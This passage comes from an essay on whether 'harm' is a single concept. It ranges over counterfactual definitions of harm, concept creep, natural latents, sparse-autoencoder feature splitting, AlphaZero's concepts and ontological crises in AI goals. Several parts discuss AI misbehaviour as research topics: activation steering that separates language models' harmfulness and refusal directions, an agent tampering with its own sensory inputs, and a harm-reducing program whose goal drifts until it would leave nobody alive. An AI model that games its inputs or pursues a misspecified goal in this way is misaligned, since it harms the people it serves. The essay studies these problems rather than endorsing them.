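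In July 2026 Adam Wingårdh argued that the standard account fails in most ordinary cases, not only in contrived ones (LSE, *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, 2026). Suppose someone punches a man outside a pub. Without the punch, the man might have walked home safely or stepped in front of a bus. If nothing settles which of these would have happened, it is neither true nor false that he would have been better off, yet the punch clearly harmed him. A defender could use probabilities instead and say that the punch made him worse off on average, but that changes the definition.

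### Two treatments with the same success rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, do use probabilities. They wanted a definition precise enough for a computer program that recommends medical treatments or manages investments. To apply it, someone first chooses a default action as the baseline. The harm of an action is then the average, over everything that might have happened, of

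max(0, wellbeing under the default action − actual wellbeing)

The "max" sets the figure to zero whenever the person would have done worse under the default, so gains for some people can't cancel losses for others.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Of every 100 patients given treatment 1, 50 would have recovered anyway and the treatment cures 30 of the other 50, so 80 survive. With treatment 2, 80 also survive, but 10 of the 20 patients it kills would have recovered without it, assuming that the allergy is unrelated to the chance of recovery.

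| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments leave 30 more patients alive than no treatment does (30 − 0 and 40 − 10), so a program that maximises survival ranks them equally. Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived. A program can also rank treatment 1 higher if it subtracts some multiple of the expected harm from the expected benefit. When Richens and colleagues applied this method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found that a slightly lower dose than the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent.

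An ordinary clinical trial can't measure this kind of harm, because no patient is both treated and untreated. If 50 per cent of untreated patients and 80 per cent of treated patients survive, the share who die because of the treatment could be anything from zero to 20 per cent. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) discusses how to calculate such limits. It also sets out a rival definition, "interventionist harm", and compares the two using treatments for tuberculosis. Richens and colleagues can give exact figures for their example only because they specified how each patient would respond.

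### A default action or a default outcome?

Beckers and colleagues start from a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An act harms someone, in their definition, if it meets two conditions:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. Doing this act rather than some alternative caused the outcome rather than a better one.

To decide what caused an outcome, we may hold some facts fixed as they actually were. In Batman's case, the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

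The default level depends on what people can reasonably expect. Beckers and colleagues think leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Johansson and Risberg deny that harm depends on context in this way. They argue that whether a man counts as "tall" depends on whether we compare him with his colleagues or with basketball players, but a mosquito bite is harmful even in a conversation about deaths. The bite example shows that a small harm is still a harm next to a large one, but not that people always compare an event with the same alternative, and the tip example suggests they don't. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against another version of the claim that harm depends on context.

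The two teams disagree about which baseline to use. In one example, a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. Beckers and colleagues object that following the guidelines is the obvious default action, so the doctor would count as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that the comparison here should be with no treatment.

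They also disagree about how many alternatives to consider. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper to *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compares an action with every alternative rather than with a single default. A simple version of this approach counts a death as a harm if any other option would have saved the patient. Treatment 1 then harms 16 patients in every hundred, because treatment 2 would have saved 80 per cent of the 20 who die. Treatment 2 also harms 16, so the difference that led doctors to prefer treatment 1 disappears. Of the 20 patients treatment 2 kills, 10 would have recovered untreated, and treatment 1 would have cured 6 of the others.

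Richens and colleagues also describe a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. By the rival definition, the officer harmed him, because a rescue would have succeeded if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

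Their most revealing examples are two cases that the same equations describe. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents another thief from taking both of his dollars. In the other, she shoots Bob dead to save him from being tortured to death. In both, she causes a bad outcome and prevents a worse one. Yet people tend to say she harmed Bob by robbing him but not by shooting him.

Richens and colleagues conclude that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer. Her act has a direct harm, which ignores its effect on what the other person does, and a total harm, which includes it. In both the theft and the shooting, the direct harm is positive and the total harm is zero. They call these "simply different types of harms", which in effect proposes a split. But this doesn't explain why people judge the theft by its direct harm and the shooting by its total harm. Bradley's suggestion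 may explain that better, since Alice robs Bob for her own gain and shoots him for his sake.

### Why broader words are not split words

In everyday use, many words for kinds of harm have become broader. The psychologist Nick Haslam calls this "concept creep" and has documented it for abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. According to *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, "bullying" in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful child. The word later came to cover new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning, online abuse and aggression among adults at work, as well as milder behaviour, including unintentional or one-off acts. People differ in how far they have adopted these broader meanings, and psychologists have developed a questionnaire, the Harm Concept Breadth Scale, to measure the differences.

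Broadening a category adds members to it, whereas splitting it produces narrower categories that allow better predictions. Someone who begins to count a single insult as bullying has lowered the threshold for bullying, not found two kinds of it. But broadening can lead to a split, as it did when buyers extended the word *yu* to jadeite from Burma. Findings about the effects of bullying on children who suffered it for years may not hold for an adult who received one rude email.

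"Racism" is a clearer candidate. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* recounts an argument by the sociologists Miles and Brown that the word first referred mainly to the belief that some races are superior, and later also to any process that keeps a subordinate group excluded, whether or not anyone intends it. The belief and the exclusion can occur separately, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

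Psychologists also disagree about how much of morality depends on perceiving harm. Kurt Gray argues that all moral judgment does, while Jonathan Haidt and others think people have several separate moral foundations, including loyalty and purity. Suppose a man spits on his grandfather's grave and nobody ever finds out. If Gray is right, people who condemn this should see a victim, perhaps the dead grandfather, whereas on Haidt's view they may condemn it as disloyal or degrading without seeing one. Neither result would settle whether harm is one thing, because people could perceive harm where nobody is worse off by any of the comparisons in the table.

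### Jade, the gene or a sound concept?

A broken leg is a loss, a bad state and a worse outcome than the alternative. Most harms are likewise all three, so they can't be sorted into separate kinds as jade can. The gene is a closer comparison. People expect a harm to be all three, just as geneticists once expected a single unit to have several functions, and the hard cases are mostly those where the three don't occur together.

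Harm could be a sound concept with some hard cases. "Bachelor" has hard cases too, such as the Pope, and nobody thinks it has split. Many of the hard cases for harm involve cannonballs and magicians, and a concept can be useful without covering them. Philosophers have also relied almost entirely on their own judgments about such cases. They have nothing like Benzer's genetic crosses, which showed that the gene's functions belonged to units of different sizes, regardless of what anyone had thought before.

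But the two treatments are a realistic example of how someone could mistakenly apply a conclusion about one kind of harm to another. A doctor might truthfully tell a grieving family that treatment 1 harms nobody, meaning that every patient who dies would also have died untreated. The family could easily take this to mean that nothing else would have helped, although treatment 2 would have saved 16 of the 20 patients who died. The doctor can prevent the misunderstanding by adding "compared with no treatment".

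## Would a more capable learner split what people leave whole?

People can use the word "harm" for years without encountering a case like the two treatments. A superhuman learner, a system that predicts and explains the world much better than people do, would encounter many more unusual cases and measure them more precisely. Better measurements helped scientists split the categories of heat, diabetes and the gene, so it might split categories that people still treat as whole. But it could also have reasons to keep a broad category.

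### How one hump becomes two groups

Suppose a merchant unknowingly mixes equal numbers of seeds from two plants that look alike. One plant's seeds average 10 mm long and the other's average 11.5 mm. Within each group, the lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1 mm. A chart of all the lengths has only one hump, even though the seeds come from two different plants.

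This is because a bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its average and upwards farther out. The midpoint between the two averages is only 0.75 mm from each, so both curves bend downwards there and their sum has a peak. For two groups of equal size and spread, a dip appears only if the averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

Now suppose the merchant also records how many days each seed takes to sprout. The two groups again average 10 and 11.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and within each group a seed's length says nothing about when it will sprout. If the merchant averages the two numbers for each seed, the groups are still 1.5 apart, but the spread within each falls to 1/√2, or about 0.71. The averages are now 1.5 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 2.1 standard deviations apart, so the chart has two humps. Each further property of this kind separates the groups more:

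| Properties measured | Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Seeds on the wrong side of a midway cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 23% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 14% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 7% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 1% |

More seeds can also reveal the groups, even if the merchant measures only length, because the single hump is slightly flatter than a bell curve. Under a common statistical rule, the Bayesian information criterion, an extra number in the description is justified only if it improves the fit by more than a penalty equal to half the natural logarithm of the number of measurements. One bell curve needs two numbers, an average and a spread, while two equal groups with the same spread need three. In this example, describing the seeds as two groups improves the fit by about 0.002 per seed. With 1,000 seeds, the improvement is about 2 and the penalty about 3.5, so one group is the better description.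 With 10,000 seeds, the improvement is about 20 and the penalty about 4.6, so two groups are better.

Unlike the clustering method in the Swedish diabetes study, this comparison can favour a single group. But it can't rule out a single kind of seed whose lengths form a flattened hump. The second property, sprouting time, is better evidence. Two kinds of seed would explain why longer seeds tend to sprout later across the whole mixture (a correlation of 0.36) but not within either group.

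### When a coarse category is good enough

A gardener who only wants to know whether the seeds will sprout within three weeks gains nothing from separating the two kinds, because nearly all will. Telling them apart takes measurement and memory, so a learner that needs short summaries should ignore the difference until it affects something the learner has to predict.

*HiPACE* (2026), a paper on summarising the internal states of language models, calculates when this trade-off favours a broad category. Suppose a text mentions *k* kinds of fruit, such as apples, bananas and pears, and each code in the summary costs λ. Separate codes cost λ*k*. A single code for "fruit" costs λ once but leaves an error of α² for each kind, where α is how far each kind differs from what they all share. The two options cost the same when

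λ*k* = λ + α²*k*, or λ = α²*k* ÷ (*k* − 1)

With three fruits, the threshold is 0.06 when α = 0.2 and 0.375 when α = 0.5. If the penalty for each code is 0.1, the learner should use the shared code in the first case and separate codes in the second.

A superhuman learner could presumably handle more codes than people can, so it would draw finer distinctions. It could still keep the broad category, just as a botanist who can identify hundreds of species still finds "tree" useful.

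### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that a learner infers rather than observes, such as the kind of seed in the merchant's mixture. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner can be sure that its latents are expressible in terms of another's. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice's latent, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

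1. Mediation: once Alice knows Λ, learning about one part tells her nothing more about the other. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: Alice can work out Λ from either part alone.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent meets both conditions and Bob's meets at least the first, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can calculate the value of Alice's. Bob's latent must contain everything that the two parts reveal about each other, because otherwise the parts would still be related once he knew its value. Each part reveals Alice's latent, so Bob's latent must determine it too.

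They also prove that no other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob's latent could be a complete description of the first part or of the second, and Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each part on its own determines her latent.

The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. The two answers will almost always agree unless the coin is very nearly fair. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer, compared with 1 bit for the flip of a fair coin. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

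Temperature is their main physical example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, you can estimate the temperature very precisely from any sizeable region. Once you know the temperature, knowing how molecules move in one region barely helps you predict how they move in a distant one. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent. Bob might describe the gas molecule by molecule and have no word for temperature, but he could still calculate it from his description.

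"Jade" can fail the first condition. Suppose a dealer buys crates that each contain either only jade or only soapstone, which is soft. Testing any stone from a crate shows whether the crate is jade, so the category meets the redundancy condition. But suppose each crate of jade comes from a single mine, and half the mines yield nephrite and half jadeite. If the dealer knows only that a crate is jade, the chance that the second stone has a density of at least 3.3 is even. Once the dealer measures the first stone's density at 2.95, that chance falls to zero. "Jade" therefore leaves out some of what the dealer can learn about one stone from another, and the name of the mineral leaves out much less.

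The result depends on how the crates were packed. If traders fill each jade crate at random with stones from many mines, knowing the first stone's density doesn't help predict the second's, and "jade" meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that some pairs of parts have no natural latent. A category can therefore be natural for one set of predictions but not another, much as "jade" supports predictions about toughness but not density.

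Even when "jade" fails, a learner who knows the minerals can translate it as "nephrite or jadeite". The learner only needs to be able to tell whether each stone is jade. But nobody can recover "nephrite" from a vocabulary that has only "jade".

Wellbeing may fail the redundancy condition, which would be a more serious problem. Suppose the correlation between how people usually feel and how they judge their lives is 0.6. Each would then account for only 36 per cent of the variation in the other (0.6²), so neither alone would be enough to work out a single overall level of wellbeing. The theorem would then not guarantee that another learner's latents determine that level.

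The theorem also assumes that both learners make the same predictions about the two parts, but a superhuman learner predicts better than people do. The guarantee therefore covers only matters that people already predict well. It ensures that Bob can calculate Alice's latent, but not that he will find it useful. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to use natural latents often, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that meets the first condition, but they suggest this rather than prove it.

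### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, replied to Wentworth in 2024 that agreement between human and AI categories would probably depend on the subject. He expected an AI to have recognisable thoughts about electrons, because any good predictor has to describe them. He expected less agreement about what one can do with things, and the least about concepts that depend on the learner's own internal workings.

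His example was the concept "easy to understand", which people have partly because thinking takes them effort. An AI that doesn't experience effort might instead have seven categories, one for each type of method that could solve a problem. Or it might only distinguish what it can predict from what it can't. He added that "easy to understand" might be general enough for the AI to have a matching concept after all.

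Yudkowsky thinks human values depend heavily on how humans work internally, and that most people overlook this because they treat the boundaries of their concepts as features of the outside world. People care, for example, about feeling happy and having some control over their own futures, and nobody can say what either involves without describing people.

Wentworth answered about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" as people do. But he thought, without being confident, that even a nonhuman mind might need the concept to predict people. He also said he would first want a powerful AI for hard science and engineering, which should need few such concepts.

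Wentworth seems right that a learner that predicts people well will probably represent what they value, since their values affect what they do. But it could represent a human category without sorting the world by it. Botanists can learn that Mongol herders call several spiny-fruited plants *zhanggu* and still class the plants in five families. Similarly, a learner could predict exactly when people will call something a harm while using three separate concepts for a loss, a bad state and a worse outcome. So Yudkowsky could be right about how the learner divides the world even if Wentworth is right that it represents the human category.

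### Do trained networks split categories?

Researchers can look for categories inside neural networks, the systems behind today's language models. As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to learn a dictionary of patterns and rewrite each list as a sum of a few of those patterns. Many of the patterns, called features, respond to something recognisable, such as mathematics or rugby.

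When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same network, one feature often becomes several, which they call feature splitting. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became separate features for letters, digits and encoded characters.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries approach a single complete list of basic features. They compared eight dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B. When they added entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones, many of the added entries helped the smaller dictionaries reproduce the model's activations more accurately, so the smaller dictionaries had missed some information altogether. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary,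 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest.

The larger dictionaries also combined things that smaller ones kept separate. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries and represent a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger one might have nine entries, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. When they broke down the entries of a dictionary with 49,152 entries, they found that "Einstein" combined patterns for science, famous people, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. These patterns resembled entries in smaller dictionaries, although the breakdown captured only about 55 per cent of the variation. They concluded that no dictionary size gives a unique set of units, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They studied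 only two models and no very large dictionaries.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the method itself would produce much of this splitting whatever the network was like. The method penalizes the total strength of the entries in use. Suppose that reproducing one list of activations takes two entries at right angles, with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7. A new entry pointing in the direction of that list needs a strength of only √(3² + 4²) = 5, which reduces the penalty to 5. With enough entries available, the method can therefore keep lowering the penalty until it has a separate entry for every example.

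For a related reason, an optimal dictionary can't contain both a "dog" feature and a "labrador" feature that is active only when "dog" is, even if the network represents both. Dorrell checked about 3,700 features in a GPT-2 dictionary and found no pair that broke this rule on the kind of text used in training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a split may reflect the model or merely improve the dictionary's score. It adds that dictionaries with too few entries merge features that tend to occur together.

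Some of these splits also separate things that people never confused. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a favourable case in which a feature for "bank" divides into "investment bank" and "river bank". This split helps researchers, but it only separates two meanings of an ambiguous word.

Feature splitting is weak evidence that better learners split more categories, because the network stays the same while the dictionary grows. Similarly, Ahlqvist's team could have asked for ten clusters instead of five without any change in the Swedish patients. A better test would apply the same tool to weaker and stronger networks and compare the results.

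### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Earlier researchers had found a "refusal direction", a pattern of activations that controls whether a model refuses, and many assumed that it also represented harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 and found that the models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

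Zhao and colleagues looked at the activations at two points, the end of the user's request and the end of the full prompt, which includes the markers that close the user's turn. They focused mainly on the models' mistakes. When a model accepted a harmful request, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first point and those for other accepted requests at the second. When a model refused a harmless request, they resembled those for other harmless requests at the first point and those for other refused requests at the second.

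The model might still have refused some harmless requests because it misjudged them as harmful. To rule this out, the researchers changed the activations directly. They asked a model whether a request to make a cake could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions had a similarity of about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

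The second half of this test is less convincing than the first, because pushing the model towards refusal might produce "No" regardless of whether it represents cake as harmful. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of its authors said that without the instruction to choose between the two words, a model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes gives an answer like "No". The first half is harder to explain away, since a direction that only made the model refuse should not make it answer "Certainly".

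The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions also varies by layer. *HARC* (2026) found the two tightly linked in the middle layers and most distinct in the late layers of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

The category that split here was the researchers' own, because people already distinguish thinking a request harmful from refusing it. The study also found that the harmfulness direction varied from one category of risk to another, while the refusal direction was more consistent. This could mean that the models have several concepts of harm. But requests about weapons also differ in subject from requests about fraud, and that alone might produce different directions.

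### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Language models learn from human writing, so their sharing human distinctions is expected. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study of its network, nevertheless found that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. This supports Wentworth's expectation that different learners will often arrive at the same categories.

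Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They began with positions in which two versions of the program, one noticeably stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each candidate concept, they found a direction in the activations that distinguished AlphaZero's chosen line of play from worse lines. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

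1. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept and kept the concept only if that version then did better on new examples. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
2. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its direction better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts that passed. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

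| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens the opponent's king, which later makes it worthwhile to give up the queen. The grandmaster chose a more natural bishop move, but after studying the concept solved two of four puzzles, up from none of four. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying the relevant concept but missed it in another afterwards.

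Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average would give a standard error of at least 0.3, though the gain would still be more than twice the error. A bigger problem is that no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely to affect players who routinely search for unusual ideas.

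The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are impossible for people to learn, because the researchers selected ones that were teachable. The 97.6 per cent of candidates they discarded at the first stage doesn't measure this either, since many may have been familiar ideas or have applied to only one position.

The new concepts also aren't clearly splits. Schut and colleagues describe them mostly as unusual combinations of familiar ideas, with less weight on the value of the pieces than human players give it. Showing a split would require evidence that AlphaZero distinguishes two things that players treat as one, such as two kinds of exposed king that call for different moves. Players could test such a distinction by seeing whether it helped them win. If a learner divided "harm" in an unfamiliar way, people could check whether its categories predicted injuries or complaints better,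 but they would have no similar score for judging which of the new categories mattered.

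## What happens to a goal stated in a word that splits?

Suppose a health service has the goal "reduce harm" and uses a computer program to help it choose among projects. At first the program treats harm as a single quantity. Later it learns to separate two things that philosophers have proposed as kinds of harm. One is loss, which means being left worse off than one would otherwise have been. The other is suffering, the most familiar way of being in a bad state. A broken leg involves both. Someone who dies painlessly in their sleep loses years of life without suffering. A patient taking a painful drug that is saving their life suffers but is not worse off overall. The program can now measure both quantities, but its goal doesn't distinguish between them.

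### Can a discovery correct a value word?

Damour found by chemical analysis that white and green jade were different materials. If value words also name natural kinds, research could show that one of these words covers two things. The philosopher Richard Boyd defends a view of goodness that allows for this in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988).

Boyd compares goodness with health, which is a cluster of properties with no single defining feature. These properties tend to occur together, either because some promote the others or because the same processes maintain them all. In his view, the things that satisfy important human needs form a similar cluster, which includes friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. These goods support one another when people have them in moderation, and arrangements such as democracy and access to education help to maintain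 the cluster. "Good" refers to this cluster because the cluster has influenced what people call good.

People therefore learn what is good partly by observation. For example, Boyd thinks people could not have discovered how much they need art until some of them had the leisure to make and enjoy it.

Boyd also describes how he could be wrong. There might be two or more stable ways of combining the goods, each of which neglects some of them, and no political or economic progress could remove the conflict. Many moral disputes would then persist because each side was attached to a different combination without realising it. People would have to separate the meanings of "good", and Boyd says the old word would have partially referred to each combination, in Field's sense.

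*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives one reason to take this possibility seriously. It argues that the mechanisms behind an organism's sense of good and bad evolved at different times and respond to different aspects of a situation, and concludes that no single utility function, meaning a rule that assigns every outcome a number for how good it is, could replace them. But separate origins don't show that the goods conflict. Boyd's cluster requires only that the goods support one another now, however they arose.

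The best-known objection to Boyd adapts Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes a planet where people use "right" to praise acts and guide their behaviour, as we do, but where a different property has shaped their use of the word. By Boyd's theory, their word means something different from ours, just as "water" does on Putnam's planet. We and they would then not really disagree about what is right, though most people think we would. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argue that anyone who treats moral words like the names of natural kinds ends up a relativist.

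Boyd can reply that human needs are similar enough for the same cluster to influence moral talk in every culture. That reply doesn't apply to a learner without human needs, and Boyd grants that a nonhuman system could understand all the facts about goodness and be indifferent to them. Some of his critics still think moral facts can be discovered. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (Brogaard and Slote, 2022) rejects his kind of theory but defends another on which moral facts are natural facts.

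Expressivists think that value words express what people care about. They point out that people who sincerely judge that they ought to give to charity seem at least somewhat motivated to give. If expressivists are right, the health service could not settle what to do about loss and suffering by measurement alone, because its staff could agree on every fact and still differ in how much they care about one compared with the other. In a related argument from 1903, G. E. Moore said that you can grant that an act has some natural property, such as preventing suffering, and still sensibly ask whether the act is good. His argument is weaker than it looks, though, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it is.

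Peter Railton's theory falls between these views. He holds that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would choose for them. His example is a traveller, Lonnie, who feels terrible and does not know that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would choose clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him whatever he now wants. Discoveries can thus correct Lonnie's view of what is good for him. But when a value word splits, the informed person who learns about the split still has to choose. Don Loeb objects that we have no idea what someone who knew everything would want.

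These theories differ less for the health service than they seem to. Under all of them, researchers could discover that loss and suffering are distinct. Even in Boyd's pessimistic case, people who learned that there are two stable combinations of goods would still not know which one to pursue.

### Why the difference can stay hidden

Philosophers often say that rival moral theories agree about almost all actual cases. Boyd's explanation is that the goods are linked, and when they rise and fall together, theories that weight them differently still reach the same verdict.

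Suppose the service scores each possible project on how much loss it prevents and how much suffering it prevents. Both sets of scores follow bell curves, and their correlation is 0.8. The two scores rank a random pair of projects in the same order about 80 per cent of the time. If the projects differ by two standard deviations in the loss they prevent, the one that prevents more loss also prevents more suffering 97 per cent of the time, so staff who meant different things by "harm" could work together for years without noticing.

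The agreement weakens when the service looks for the very best project. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) illustrates this with arm strength and grip strength, which are strongly correlated, although the person with the strongest arm in its data does not have the strongest grip. *Why the tails come apart* (2015) gives the example of basketball. Height helps, and the average player in the NBA is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but thousands of taller American men don't play in the NBA. In our example, the project that prevents the most loss has an expected suffering score of only 0.8 times its loss score:

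| Projects to choose from | Best score on loss | Its expected score on suffering | Projects that beat that suffering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | about 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.9 | about 50 |

So the more projects a program can search, the further its winner falls from the best score on the other measure. A project with a suffering score of 3.9 is still outstanding, so this gap alone is not alarming. It becomes dangerous when the program can raise one score only by lowering the other.

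Suppose the first ten units of the budget go to vaccines and safer roads, and each unit prevents one unit of loss and one of suffering. After that, the service can only trade one against the other. It can keep dying patients alive in pain, which prevents loss but adds suffering, or sedate patients so heavily that they miss most of their waking lives, which prevents suffering but adds loss. Each unit spent on either option prevents two units of one and adds one unit of the other.

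| Budget | Spent after the first ten units on | Loss prevented | Suffering prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | preventing loss | 14 | 8 |
| 20 | preventing loss | 30 | 0 |
| 30 | preventing loss | 50 | −10 |
| 30 | both equally | 20 | 20 |

With a budget of ten, the service never needs to decide whether "harm" means loss or suffering. With a budget of 30, a program designed to minimize loss would leave patients suffering more than if the service had done nothing. The service could not predict this from its past records, because loss and suffering always fell together while the budget was small. A program designed to minimize suffering could do even worse, since the surest way to end suffering is to leave nobody alive.

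### Matching old states to new ones

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers agents that replace their ontology, the set of things and properties they use to describe the world. A goal that refers to things in the old ontology may have no clear meaning in the new one, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that should keep a region at a certain temperature and that defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer evaluate anything.

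A designer could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the inputs are only a proxy for what the designer cares about. For the health service, readings would be only a proxy for patients' health. De Blanc also notes that the agent may tamper with its inputs.

He proposes translating the goal instead. The method applies to simple models with a finite number of states:

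1. For each model, write down the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the probability of what the agent will observe in each state.
2. Define a translation, φ, that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over the old states, and a second translation that goes the other way.
3. Adjust both translations until each model, used through them, predicts as nearly as possible what the other predicts.
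4. Value each new state at the average value of the old states it translates into, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns there are five places. The best translation after ten runs matched each end with the same end in the old model, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place almost evenly between the old second and third, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other place had a value of 0, as expected.

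Suppose instead that the designer had wanted the agent to stand in the third of the four places, which is both third from the left and second from the right. In a corridor of five, these are two different places. De Blanc's translation gives the new fourth place a value of 1 and the new third place 0.496, so the agent goes to the fourth, which is second from the right. If the designer had chosen the old place for its distance from the left end, the agent is now in the wrong place.

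"Reduce harm" has the same problem. The program's old model has two states for a patient, harmed and unharmed. The new one has four: neither loss nor suffering, both, loss alone and suffering alone. The first two are easy to translate. But a patient in pain looks and behaves much like those the program used to class as harmed, while a patient who never hears of a treatment that would have given them ten more years looks unharmed. To use invented figures, the method might match suffering alone with "harmed" at a probability of 0.9 and loss alone at 0.2. The program would then treat suffering as four and a half times as important as loss. That ratio reflects how closely each state resembles the old idea of harm when making predictions, and a patient might well weigh the two differently.

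De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, notes that it would take too much computation for large models, and says he wants to raise the question rather than settle it.

### Rescuing the goal

In *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI and mathematics, Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake. Scientists tell them that heat is disordered motion of particles. The people could conclude that heat doesn't exist and that nothing they valued exists. Or they could conclude that heat is moving particles, and go on valuing it. Yudkowsky recommends the second response as a default. When something people value turns out to consist of something else, he thinks they should feel about the second thing as they felt about the first.

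Yudkowsky presents this as advice, not as a fact about how minds work. Someone could consistently stop caring about warmth or consistently care about moving particles, so consistency alone doesn't determine which a confused person should do. He appeals instead to the intuition that it isn't sensible to end up valuing nothing. One of his tests is to ask what you would have valued if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had suggested that you panic about it.

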